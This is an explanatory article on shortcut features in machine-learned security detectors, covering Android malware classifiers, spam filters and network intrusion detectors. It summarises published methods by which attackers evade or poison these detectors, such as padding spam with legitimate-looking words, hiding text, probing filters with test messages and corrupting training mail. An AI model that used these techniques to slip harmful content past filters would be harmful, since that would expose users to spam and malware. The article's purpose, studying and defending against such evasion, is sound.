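# Shortcut features in machine-learned security detectors and how attackers exploited them

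## What a shortcut feature is and why detectors learn them

A machine-learned security detector labels an input, such as an email, a file, a web page or a flow of network traffic, as malicious or harmless, using a rule derived from examples. Its developers collect many inputs whose labels they already know, and a learning algorithm searches for measurable properties that separate the two groups. Spam filters, intrusion detectors, phishing filters and malware classifiers all work this way. The property that best separates the groups in the collection may reflect where the examples came from, or a habit that attackers happened to have at the time, rather than anything that makes an input harmful. An attacker who discovers such a property can often change it without changing the attack.

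### From examples to a score

Developers first turn each input into features, meaning measurable properties on which the label will depend: whether an email contains a given word, say, or how large a file is. Call them x₁ to xₙ. One of the simplest detectors gives every feature a weight, positive if the feature points towards malice and negative if it points away, and adds up the products:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

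If the score s is above a threshold t, the detector labels the input malicious. Training sets the weights so that malicious examples score high and harmless ones score low. The threshold is a separate choice. Lowering it raises recall, the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built DREBIN, a detector of exactly this form for Android phones. DREBIN reads an app without running it and collects eight sets of text strings, including the permissions the app requests, the names its developer gave to its components, the sensitive system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Each of the roughly 545,000 distinct strings is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it does not. Any one app contains only a tiny fraction of these strings,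 so DREBIN computes the score by adding the weights of just those strings. The weights come from a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups of examples. In a test with 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, DREBIN caught 94% of the malware and raised a false alarm on 1% of the harmless apps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector raises an alarm when the weights of an app's strings add up to more than 0.5. Permission to send text messages has a weight of 1.2, a certain server address 0.8, and the address of Google's app store −1.6. An app with the first two strings scores 2.0 and triggers the alarm. The same app with all three scores 0.4 and passes. Because the weights are added, a sign of harmlessness always offsets a sign of harm, even when the two are unrelated. Neural networks use a far more complicated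 function than a sum, but developers usually train them for the same goal of making few errors on the labelled examples.

### Shortcut features and spurious correlations

That goal favours any feature that separates the examples. A shortcut feature does so without having any necessary connection with the harm to be detected. The statistical association that makes it look useful is a spurious correlation. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, formally distinguishes such correlations in the data from a model's reliance on them. An attribute a and a label y form a suspect pair when, in the training data, P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), which means that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The trained model may rely on only some of the attributes in such pairs.

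The inequality holds for every informative feature, good or bad, so statistics alone can't show that a correlation is spurious. That takes a judgement about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) makes this judgement explicit by marking some input features as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. It counts any correlation between the remaining features and the label as spurious, even a perfect one. In security, an expert usually makes the judgement. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza et al., 2025) describes spurious correlations as features that weigh heavily in a model's decision although domain knowledge shows them to be useless.

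Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give the example of an intrusion detector whose training attacks came largely from one region of the network. The model may learn to recognise a range of IP addresses and nothing about attacks. They add that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and a valid signal for another, and they advise researchers to state the purpose beforehand. For example, DREBIN's designers included network addresses as features because some belong to botnets (groups of hijacked machines under common control) and recur across malware samples. Such an address is good evidence for blocking a botnet that is active now but poor evidence for recognising malicious behaviour in general, since the operators can move to another address.

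Spurious correlations can come from the world itself or from the way someone collected the data. Steinmann and colleagues illustrate both with a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, so even a perfect sample of the world would contain that correlation. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from the way someone assembled the collection. Sampling bias, a difference between the collected examples and the inputs the detector receives in use, produces this second kind of correlation. Security researchers are especially exposed to it. Arp and colleagues point out that representative data are hard to get in this field, so researchers commonly combine sources of uneven quality or generate synthetic data. When the malicious examples come from one source and the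 harmless ones from another, any difference between the sources can become a shortcut.

A model may use the shortcut even when relevant features are also available, and Steinmann and colleagues collect several reasons for this from the literature. Training tends to settle on whatever is easiest to learn, and the shortcut is often simpler than the real signal. It may also be less noisy, which makes it the better predictor within the collection. Very large models can also memorise the few examples in which the shortcut fails, which removes the pressure to learn anything else.

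Arp and colleagues measured the preference for shortcuts in programs that identify the author of a piece of source code. They used 1,632 files by 204 entrants in a Google programming contest. Many entrants paste a personal template into every file, including code that the solution never uses. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy fell by only 6% for one method and 7% for the other. Both methods had relied on the template even though the rest of the code contained enough evidence of coding style.

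### Why a random test split cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers normally check a detector by splitting their examples at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. This catches overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of particular training examples and fails on new ones, but it does not catch shortcuts. If 99% of the apps with a certain mark are malicious in the whole collection, about 99% will be malicious in each random part, and a rule based on the mark will do equally well in both.

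Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a toy task. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three work equally well on test pictures drawn in the same way, so the test score can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position. They define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on an out-of-distribution test, whose inputs are produced in a systematically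 different way.

Geirhos and colleagues also report a medical case that closely resembles the security ones. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues note that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets, so collecting more data does not solve the problem by itself.

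Change in the data over time is a separate problem from shortcuts, though it often exposes them. A detector can rely on features that truly reflect how current malware works and still decay, because attackers write new malware that works differently. A random split hides this decay too, because it mixes old and new samples in both the training and test sets. In *A Deep Dive Inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2022) retrained DREBIN separately on apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019, with a random split within each year, and obtained F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) between 0.925 and 0.979. They contrast these scores with an earlier study, TESSERACT, in which DREBIN was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, and its performance dropped markedly. Such a drop alone does not show how much of it comes from new kinds of malware and how much from shortcuts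 that stopped working.

Shortcuts also differ from the adversarial perturbations known from image recognition, which are changes too small for a person to see that cause a wrong prediction. An attacker typically computes such a perturbation for a particular model, and it may have no meaning that anyone could name. The shortcuts in this history are usually easy to identify, such as a word or an address, and the same change may work on many inputs. The distinction isn't always clear, because Geirhos and colleagues also count some nearly invisible image patterns as shortcut features. It is clearer in a detector like DREBIN, where a string is either present in the app or absent and can't be changed by a small amount.

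### Android apps from different markets

The clearest example in security is an experiment by Arp and colleagues on where Android apps come from. Researchers often draw their apps from AndroZoo, a collection that then held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, Google's official store, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps from AndroZoo without accounting for their source will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

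To see what this does to a detector, the researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina, to the first dataset and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app. They then trained a linear support vector machine twice on each dataset, once with DREBIN's features and once with those of OPSEQS, a detector based on sequences of program instructions.

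| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese-market malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese-market malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 score | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

DREBIN's recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, meaning it would miss 154 of every 1,000 malicious apps, up from 36. Accuracy, the share of all apps labeled correctly, fell only from 0.994 to 0.980 because harmless apps outnumber malicious ones ten to one. A program that called every app harmless would catch no malware but still reach an accuracy of 0.909 on the same data.

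The learned weights suggested the cause, since the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app. Presumably apps in Google's store link to it more often than apps in Chinese markets do. Arp and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned to distinguish the origins of apps. This slightly overstates the result, because a recall of 0.846 without the difference in origin means that the classifier had also learned a good deal about malware.

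Malware on Google Play may be harder to detect because it got past Google's own screening, but a second experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The researchers trained and tested DREBIN on one market at a time, with 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps from each. Recall was 0.801 on Anzhi and 0.762 on AppChina. Malware from these two markets was easy to catch when the harmless apps came from Google Play, but considerably harder when they came from the same market as the malware. Harmless apps in the Chinese markets may look more like malware, which would account for part of the gap. All these figures are probably too high in absolute terms because, as the researchers acknowledge, their set-up ignored the dates of the apps.

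### How common shortcuts are in published research

The Android experiment was part of a wider review. Arp and colleagues chose 30 prominent papers from the four leading security conferences and checked each for ten common methodological errors. The papers date from 2011 to 2020, according to the group's later summary, *Taking the Red Pill* (2023). Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third joined the discussion to settle disputes. They marked an error as present if it affected the experiments throughout and was uncorrected, partly present if the authors had dealt with some of its effect, and not present if the authors had corrected it or narrowed their claims to fit. They could also mark an error as not applicable or unclear from the text, and in doubtful cases they decided in the paper's favour. Their agreement before discussion was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832,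 where 1 is perfect agreement.

They found spurious correlations in six of the 30 papers, or 20%. The true number could well be higher, because spurious correlations were among the errors most often coded as unclear. Many papers didn't try to explain what their model's decisions depended on, and without such an analysis or access to the data, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects a shortcut. Sampling bias, the usual cause, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. The 30 papers were selected from well-known work, not sampled at random, so the 20% is a poor estimate for the field as a whole. It does show that peer review at the best conferences let the problem through. The group's main recommendation is to apply explanation techniques, which trace a prediction back to individual features. They also used one of these techniques to find shortcuts in a neural network meant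 to discover software vulnerabilities.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) repeated this review with 72 papers on language models and security published in 2023 and 2024. They judged spurious correlations present in four papers (5.6%), partly present in one and likely present in 17 (23.6%). Only two of these 22 papers discussed the problem. The fall from 20% to 5.6% is not evidence of improvement, because the earlier review had no "likely present" category for strong suspicion without proof, and most of the later review's cases are in that category. Large models behind a commercial interface are also harder to inspect than a list of weights.

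### What an adversary adds

A shortcut feature causes occasional errors in ordinary testing, but an attacker who knows about it can cause those errors at will. The recall of 0.846 in the Android experiment was measured on malware whose developers, as far as anyone knows, had never heard of the detector. An attacker who knew that the detector treated the store's address as a sign of harmlessness could add it to every malicious app, since an app can contain an address that it never contacts. Changing a malicious input so that a trained detector labels it harmless is called evasion. The experiment did not include an attacker, so it doesn't show how far evasion would lower recall.

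How much an attacker gains by changing one feature depends on that feature's weight. In the invented example above, the malicious app scored 1.5 over the threshold, and adding a single string with a weight of −1.6 was enough to hide it. If no weight had been larger than 0.3 in either direction, the attacker would have needed at least five changes. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, applies this reasoning by penalising large weights during training, so that the detector relies more evenly on its features. It reports that this improves security under attack. An attacker who has to alter very many features may be unable to do so without breaking the malware's function.

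Spreading a detector's weights over thousands of features gives little protection if attackers can freely change most of them. Daoudi and colleagues counted DREBIN's features in four datasets and found that at least 88.9% were component names or network addresses, which an app's developer chooses and can change without affecting what the app does. This count doesn't measure how much those features influence the detector, and the researchers say the importance of each one is hard to quantify.

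Attackers can also act earlier and plant the correlation themselves through poisoning, which means influencing the examples a detector learns from. In a backdoor, a few doctored training examples teach a model to give a chosen label whenever a certain trigger appears. Steinmann and colleagues observe that a backdoor is a shortcut planted on purpose. For these reasons, Arp and colleagues hold that researchers should in most cases assume an adaptive attacker, one who studies or probes the particular detector and changes tactics in response. More than half of the 30 papers they reviewed did not give a fully appropriate account of the attacker.

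## Spam filters and the vocabulary of legitimate mail

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a spam filter that needed little more than two piles of old email. His program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 honest ones. From the two counts it worked out the probability that a message containing the word was spam. A word that occurred only in spam received 0.99, and a word that occurred only in honest mail received 0.01. For each new message, the program took the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from the neutral value of 0.5 and combined them:

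P = a / (a + b), where a = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ and b = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)

Graham's filter treated a message as spam if it estimated the probability of spam to be above 0.9. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

### Why honest words count

The formula gives good and bad words equal weight, so a word at 0.01 cancels a word at 0.99. Words such as "though", "tonight" and "apparently" counted as evidence that a message was legitimate because they were rare in spam, which consists mostly of sales pitches in a narrow vocabulary. They are shortcut features because they show only that a message resembles the recipient's usual mail, not what it sells. Graham received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked as "a kind of password" for reaching him. One advertisement got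 past his filter because it happened to contain the names of several programming languages and of a friend.

The most popular type of spam filter at the time was naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence. In its standard form, each word has a weight:

w = log( P(word | spam) / P(word | honest mail) )

The filter adds up these weights, as DREBIN does. In a toy filter with a threshold of 1.0, "cheap" might have a weight of +1.0, "mortgage" +1.5, and two place names from the recipient's area −1.0 each. If the weights use natural logarithms, a word with a weight of −1.0 is about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. A message offering a cheap mortgage scores 2.5, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the two place names, the score falls to 0.5 and the filter lets the message through.

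The negative weights help legitimate mail get through the filter. A letter from the recipient's own bank about an existing mortgage would score 1.5 on the word "mortgage" alone, and the filter would block it. The local names lower its score to −0.5. They are useful evidence as long as spammers don't include them.

### How many words an attacker needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much padding it takes to get real spam through. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. The maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, also adds up weights but sets them all together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though that figure partly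 reflects users' labelling mistakes. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

An attacker who can't observe the filter has to guess which words are good. The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam, and samples of spam are easy to collect. When news articles were the sample of ordinary English, 112 words were enough against the naive Bayes filter, but the maximum entropy filter required 735. With old messages from Usenet, an online discussion network, naive Bayes required 257 words and maximum entropy 149. Because the better list depended on the filter, an attacker without feedback wouldn't know which to use.

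An attacker with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones it blocks. That reduces the number of words considerably:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 words | 149 words |
| Feedback, any words that help | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Feedback, the words that help most | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

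The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but nine added words could defeat it. Its strongest sign of legitimate mail carried 63% of the weight needed to get the median spam message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A stronger penalty on large weights during training forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter remained easier to fool than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable for an attacker to send 100,000 test messages to reach 10 million people, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

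The figures for attacks without feedback were calculated from typical word weights, not by counting delivered mail. Both filters also applied the same word weights to all users, whereas Graham wanted a separate filter for each person. In his *Plan for Spam FAQ*, he argued that the words that best identify legitimate mail, such as friends' nicknames and terms from one's work, differ for every recipient, and that spammers cannot discover them.

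### Whether random words ever worked

Adding random dictionary words made the spam in Lowd and Meek's study easier to catch, because the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, call this tactic the most common attack on Bayesian filters and explain why it backfired. Most dictionary words are uncommon, and legitimate mail uses a fairly restricted vocabulary. Since spammers were already adding random words, an unusual word was more likely to come from spam.

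An earlier experiment, reported in Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), had different results. They added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message and ran 1,000 versions of each length through two free filters. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", was much weaker. With 100 common English words added, it labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions legitimate and the other 57 unsure. Random dictionary words also worked against SpamBayes, but many more were needed. It labelled none of the versions legitimate with 100 random words added, but 858 with 400. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped only a little.

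Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed this dispute and noted that opinions followed commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, claimed that added words defeated Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that the words had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, since he belonged to the project behind POPFile, another Bayesian filter, but he had published attacks on it too. In his test of random words, only 0.04% of the altered spam got through. He reported the criticism that Wittel and Wu's test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Wittel and Wu's result also rests on a single spam message, so it shows that SpamBayes could fail in this way but not how often it would.

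Graham-Cumming found an attack that worked on POPFile. He sent one user 10,000 messages containing random words, each with a remote image that signalled when the message was opened. From these signals he found a small set of words that would get spam through to that user. Blocking remote images stops the attack. He concluded that attacks on Bayesian filters were real, "but either impractical or defeatable". That is fair for attackers who guess blindly or get no feedback from a well-run personal filter, but it understates the risk to a filter shared by millions of accounts, because a spammer can open an account there and run tests.

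### What spammers were seen doing

Spammers padded their messages with words meant to confuse filters. *Invisible Ink*, a Virus Bulletin catalogue entry from January 2003, describes hiding these words as white text on a white background. Its example uses obscure words, a kind that later tests found counterproductive. In slides from 2004, Graham-Cumming called such hidden text "a spammer favourite" for inserting good words, and estimated that 80% of spam used some kind of trick or disguise. The SpamAssassin filter's developers (2004) listed random gibberish and snippets of real prose in nearly invisible fonts among the evasions they knew.

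Wittel and Wu found that spammers mostly tried to stop the filter from reading the bad words, for instance by splitting them with spaces or substituting letters, rather than adding good words. None of these sources documents a spammer who ranked words through tens of thousands of test messages, as Lowd and Meek did. However, *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), an account of Google's mail filtering, describes simpler testing by spammers "who regularly test if their messages are delivered". It therefore advises against sorting a user's spam folder by score or printing the score in a message's header.

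### Retraining the filter

Words typical of legitimate mail stop helping spam get through if spammers overuse them and the filter keeps learning. Lowd and Meek tested this by adding words to each spam message one at a time until it got through or they had added 100 words. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 87% for a naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for a maximum entropy filter. After retraining on a separate set of altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

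The tests of the retrained filters drew words from the same lists that had produced the new training examples, which favours the defence. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, confirmed that retraining works but pointed out that it helps only if the next attack uses the same words. In their tests, once the training spam contained 30 added words per altered message, good words in new spam made that spam easier to catch. An attacker who finds a new list regains the advantage. The outcome therefore depends on whether the filter's operators can collect labelled examples faster than spammers can change their vocabulary.

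### Scoring a message in segments

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a filter that doesn't let good words offset bad ones so freely. It divides each message into segments, estimates for each segment j the probability pⱼ that it is spam, and combines the results as follows:

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The filter marks a message as spam if any one segment is clearly spam, even if the others look legitimate. In the toy example, "cheap" and "mortgage" would form their own segment, so place names elsewhere in the message wouldn't get it past the filter.

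They tested the idea on 36,674 messages from a public collection, always training on older mail and testing on newer mail. In the strongest version of the attack, half of the spam messages carried 500 added good words each. The researchers compared recall at a fixed precision of 0.9. The table includes the three ordinary filters and two ways of forming segments, one that cuts the message in half and one that sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups.

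| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Segments: message halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Segments: words sorted by type | 0.963 | 0.927 |

The attack altered only half of the spam, so a recall of 0.500 means that naive Bayes missed nearly all of the altered messages. Sorting the words prevented most of the damage but lowered recall by about two percentage points when there was no attack. Cutting messages in half was a much weaker defense, and an attacker could defeat it by scattering the good words through the text, which lowered recall further to 0.506.

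Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and honest-looking words. The filter was then immune to added words, but its recall never exceeded 0.757, even without an attack. The vocabulary of honest mail therefore carried much information about which messages were spam, and developers could not simply delete it. The segmented filter was still vulnerable to an attacker who knew the exact features and added every good word among them to every spam message. Under that attack, even its best version fell to a recall of 0.743 and a precision of 0.772. The researchers considered all the filters defeated, though they thought no real spammer would have such knowledge.

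### Evidence the sender controls less

A spammer can type any word into a message, but some evidence is harder to fake. Graham expected headers to be harder to disguise than text, because they reflect the servers and software that a spammer uses. Google later made greater use of this kind of evidence by scoring senders' reputations. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that counts spam and honest mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain, using both automatic labels and users' reports. It turns the counts into a score and sends mail from sources with a very low score straight to the spam folder. Two authentication standards, SPF and DKIM, let the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names.

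Spammers responded by opening thousands of accounts at established free mail services, whose messages pass authentication and come from a respected domain. Those services required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, so spammers had people solve the puzzles. Reputation still describes the sender rather than the offer, so an attacker who acquires a good one gains as much as from adding a word typical of legitimate mail. But accounts take money or effort to obtain and a provider can close them, whereas spammers can use any number of place names for free.

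### Poisoning the training mail

Retraining gives attackers another way to attack a spam filter, because they send some of the mail it learns from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) used this method to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. They assumed an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, the organisation correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

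SpamBayes bases its score for a word on s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose, with invented counts, that a word occurs in 10 of 5,000 legitimate training messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, so its score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 messages that all contain the word, s rises to 101/5,101, or about 0.02, while h stays at 0.002, and the score rises to 0.91. Most words are rare in any one person's mail, so a small number of messages can turn a large part of the vocabulary from signs of legitimate mail into signs of spam.

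Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages to a spam filter's training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Each attack message contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet posts. With attack messages making up about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and the researchers judged that most users would have no reason to keep using the filter. They also note that the attack messages are very large. At 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who checked message size would probably notice, although Nelson and colleagues think attackers could adapt to such checks.

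A narrower attack needs fewer words but some knowledge of the victim. For instance, a company that wants to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer might send the customer spam that contains the rival's name and products. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in a target message, the attack changed the filter's label for 60% of the 20 messages tested.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each new message before accepting it for training. It trains a small filter with and without the message and compares the errors the two versions make on known mail. The defence caught every attack message that contained a whole dictionary and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, because that attack causes harm only when the message it targets arrives.

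Graham-Cumming's 2006 review describes a much less efficient form of poisoning. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one invented word, which diluted the scores of all the real spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered.

Attackers have also tried to poison Gmail's filter in the opposite direction, by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say how far they succeeded. He recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, and checking each new version of the filter against a fixed set of known messages before release.

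### Large filters and hidden text

By 2018, according to Bursztein, Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and other techniques that Google kept secret. An attacker therefore had to get the same message past all of them. Spammers still found new ways to pad their messages. One noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several attachment parts, and filled a hidden part with the names of reputable domains.

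Hidden text is still common. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) examined a large collection of unsolicited mail for content that filters can read but recipients can't see. In *Too salty to handle* (2025), the security company Cisco Talos reports that attackers widely use formatting code to hide irrelevant text in malicious email. Some of this text has a different target from the old good words. SC Media's *Hidden text salting in scam emails ramps up* (2025) reports Talos's finding that attackers also used hidden text to mislead Microsoft's language detection.

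Cisco, which sells email security, claims that the practice challenges even advanced machine-learned defences, but it reports no measured success rate in these accounts. Cisco Talos also found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. Concealment is therefore a useful warning sign, much as random dictionary words once were. But some legitimate senders also hide text, so blocking every message that contains it would block legitimate mail too.

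## Intrusion detectors that recognised the test network

Spam filter developers can train on plenty of real mail, much of it labelled by users, but researchers who work on network intrusion detection rarely have comparable data. Organisations seldom release full recordings of their traffic because it contains private messages and passwords, and it takes an expert to work out which connections were attacks. Many researchers therefore build a small test network, run programs that imitate ordinary users, and launch attacks themselves, so they know which of the recorded traffic was hostile. But the attacks then come from particular machines at particular times, and a detector can learn to recognise those machines and times instead of the attacks.

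### The 1999 DARPA data

The best-known early recording of this kind comes from an evaluation that MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1999 for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The evaluation provided three weeks of training data, two of them free of attacks, and two weeks of test data with 201 attacks. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. The organisers ranked each system by the share of attacks it caught among those it was designed to catch, allowing at most 100 false alarms. The four best systems caught between 40% and 55%.

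In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) examined why some detectors did well on this recording, which they had used to develop several anomaly detectors. These learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, so it may catch new ones, but it works only if the normal traffic in its training data is as varied as the normal traffic it will monitor.

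One of their detectors, PHAD, caught many attacks because of a packet field called the time-to-live, or TTL. The sending computer sets its starting value, and every router on the way lowers it by one. In the DARPA data, hostile packets arrived with a TTL one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan attributed this to how the simulation was set up, with attacks and background traffic coming from different physical machines even when the packets carried the same sender's address. Seven unrelated attacks had TTL values of 253 or 126, neither of which occurred in the training traffic.

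### A detector that reads one byte

To show how much such artefacts could contribute to a score, Mahoney and Chan built a detector that "could not possibly work". It examines only packets that open a connection to the protected network, and reads a single byte of each. During training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. Afterwards, it raises an alarm at any new value, unless it has already found an anomaly in the past minute.

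The researchers tried different bytes on the first two weeks of data and kept the 16 versions that looked useful. They trained these on the third week and tested them on the last two, in which 177 of the attacks were visible. The table shows five of the versions, and its last column gives the results with real traffic mixed in, as described below.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
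|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The best version caught 79 of the 177 attacks, or 45%, which would have made it competitive with the leading entrants of 1999. The comparison is loose because Mahoney and Chan picked the best of 16 versions after seeing the results, while the entrants built their systems without the test data. But the organisers also scored each entrant only on the kinds of attack it was meant to catch. The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of byte, since each of the four bytes of the sender's address caught at least 64 attacks.

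Addresses worked so well for detecting attacks because the simulation had so few of them. Only 29 remote addresses opened connections during the two attack-free weeks, so a new address in the test data was very often an attacker's. On a public web server, new visitors are normal. Mahoney and Chan compared the simulation with traffic from their university department's main server, which received connections from 24,924 addresses, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recording.

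The effect is easy to see in the formula that their more serious detectors used to score a value never seen in training:

score = t × n / r

Here t is the time since the last anomaly, n is the number of training examples, and r is the number of different values among them. For senders' addresses, n / r was 50,650 / 29, or about 1,750, in the simulation and 210,297 / 24,924, or about 8, on the real server. With the same t, a new address would score about 200 times as high in the simulation as on the real server.

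Other properties were just as uniform. The simulated traffic contained 9 different TTL values, against 177 in the real traffic, and 5 browser descriptions, against 807. Real traffic also contained many errors, such as misspelled keywords and damaged packets, which the simulation lacked. An anomaly detector trained on such clean data would raise many more false alarms on a real network.

### What real traffic changed

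Mahoney and Chan then merged the university traffic into the DARPA recording, hour by hour, and left the simulated attacks in place. The version that read the third byte of the address now raised no alarms, true or false, presumably because real visitors had supplied nearly every possible value during training. The version that read the first byte still detected four attacks, all floods in which the attacker forges senders' addresses from an unassigned range, so the address was real evidence of the attack.

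The researchers repeated the comparison with five proper anomaly detectors, four of which they had written themselves. For each attack caught, they judged whether the property that triggered the alarm was plausibly connected to the attack, using rules they admit were somewhat subjective. One detector, LERAD, caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic, 49 of them for a plausible reason. In the mixed traffic it caught 30, including 25 for a plausible reason. The share of plausible detections rose from 56% to 83%, but their number fell by almost half. The simulated background had therefore also made genuine signs of attack easier to notice than they would be on a busy network.

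These figures are based on traffic from one university server, and that traffic was not entirely free of attacks. They were still a clear warning, but the warning had limited effect. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) notes that researchers had widely used the DARPA data even though its artefacts were known. A related recording from 1998 was the basis of KDD Cup 1999, a machine-learning competition whose dataset remained in use for many years.

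### How Trustee explains a model

It is easy to see what a one-byte detector has learned, but not what a neural network with hundreds of inputs has learned. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee for this purpose. It imitates a trained model with a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no comparisons, each on one feature, that ends in a label. Trustee needs only the data and the ability to query the model, so it works with any kind of classifier. It proceeds as follows:

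1. It runs the model on the training data and records the model's answers. The tree will learn to predict these answers, not the true labels.
2. It draws a random sample of the data, 30% in the suggested settings, trains a tree on part of the sample and tests it on the rest.
3. Wherever the tree and the model disagree, it adds those inputs to the data again with the model's answers, so that later trees get more practice on them.
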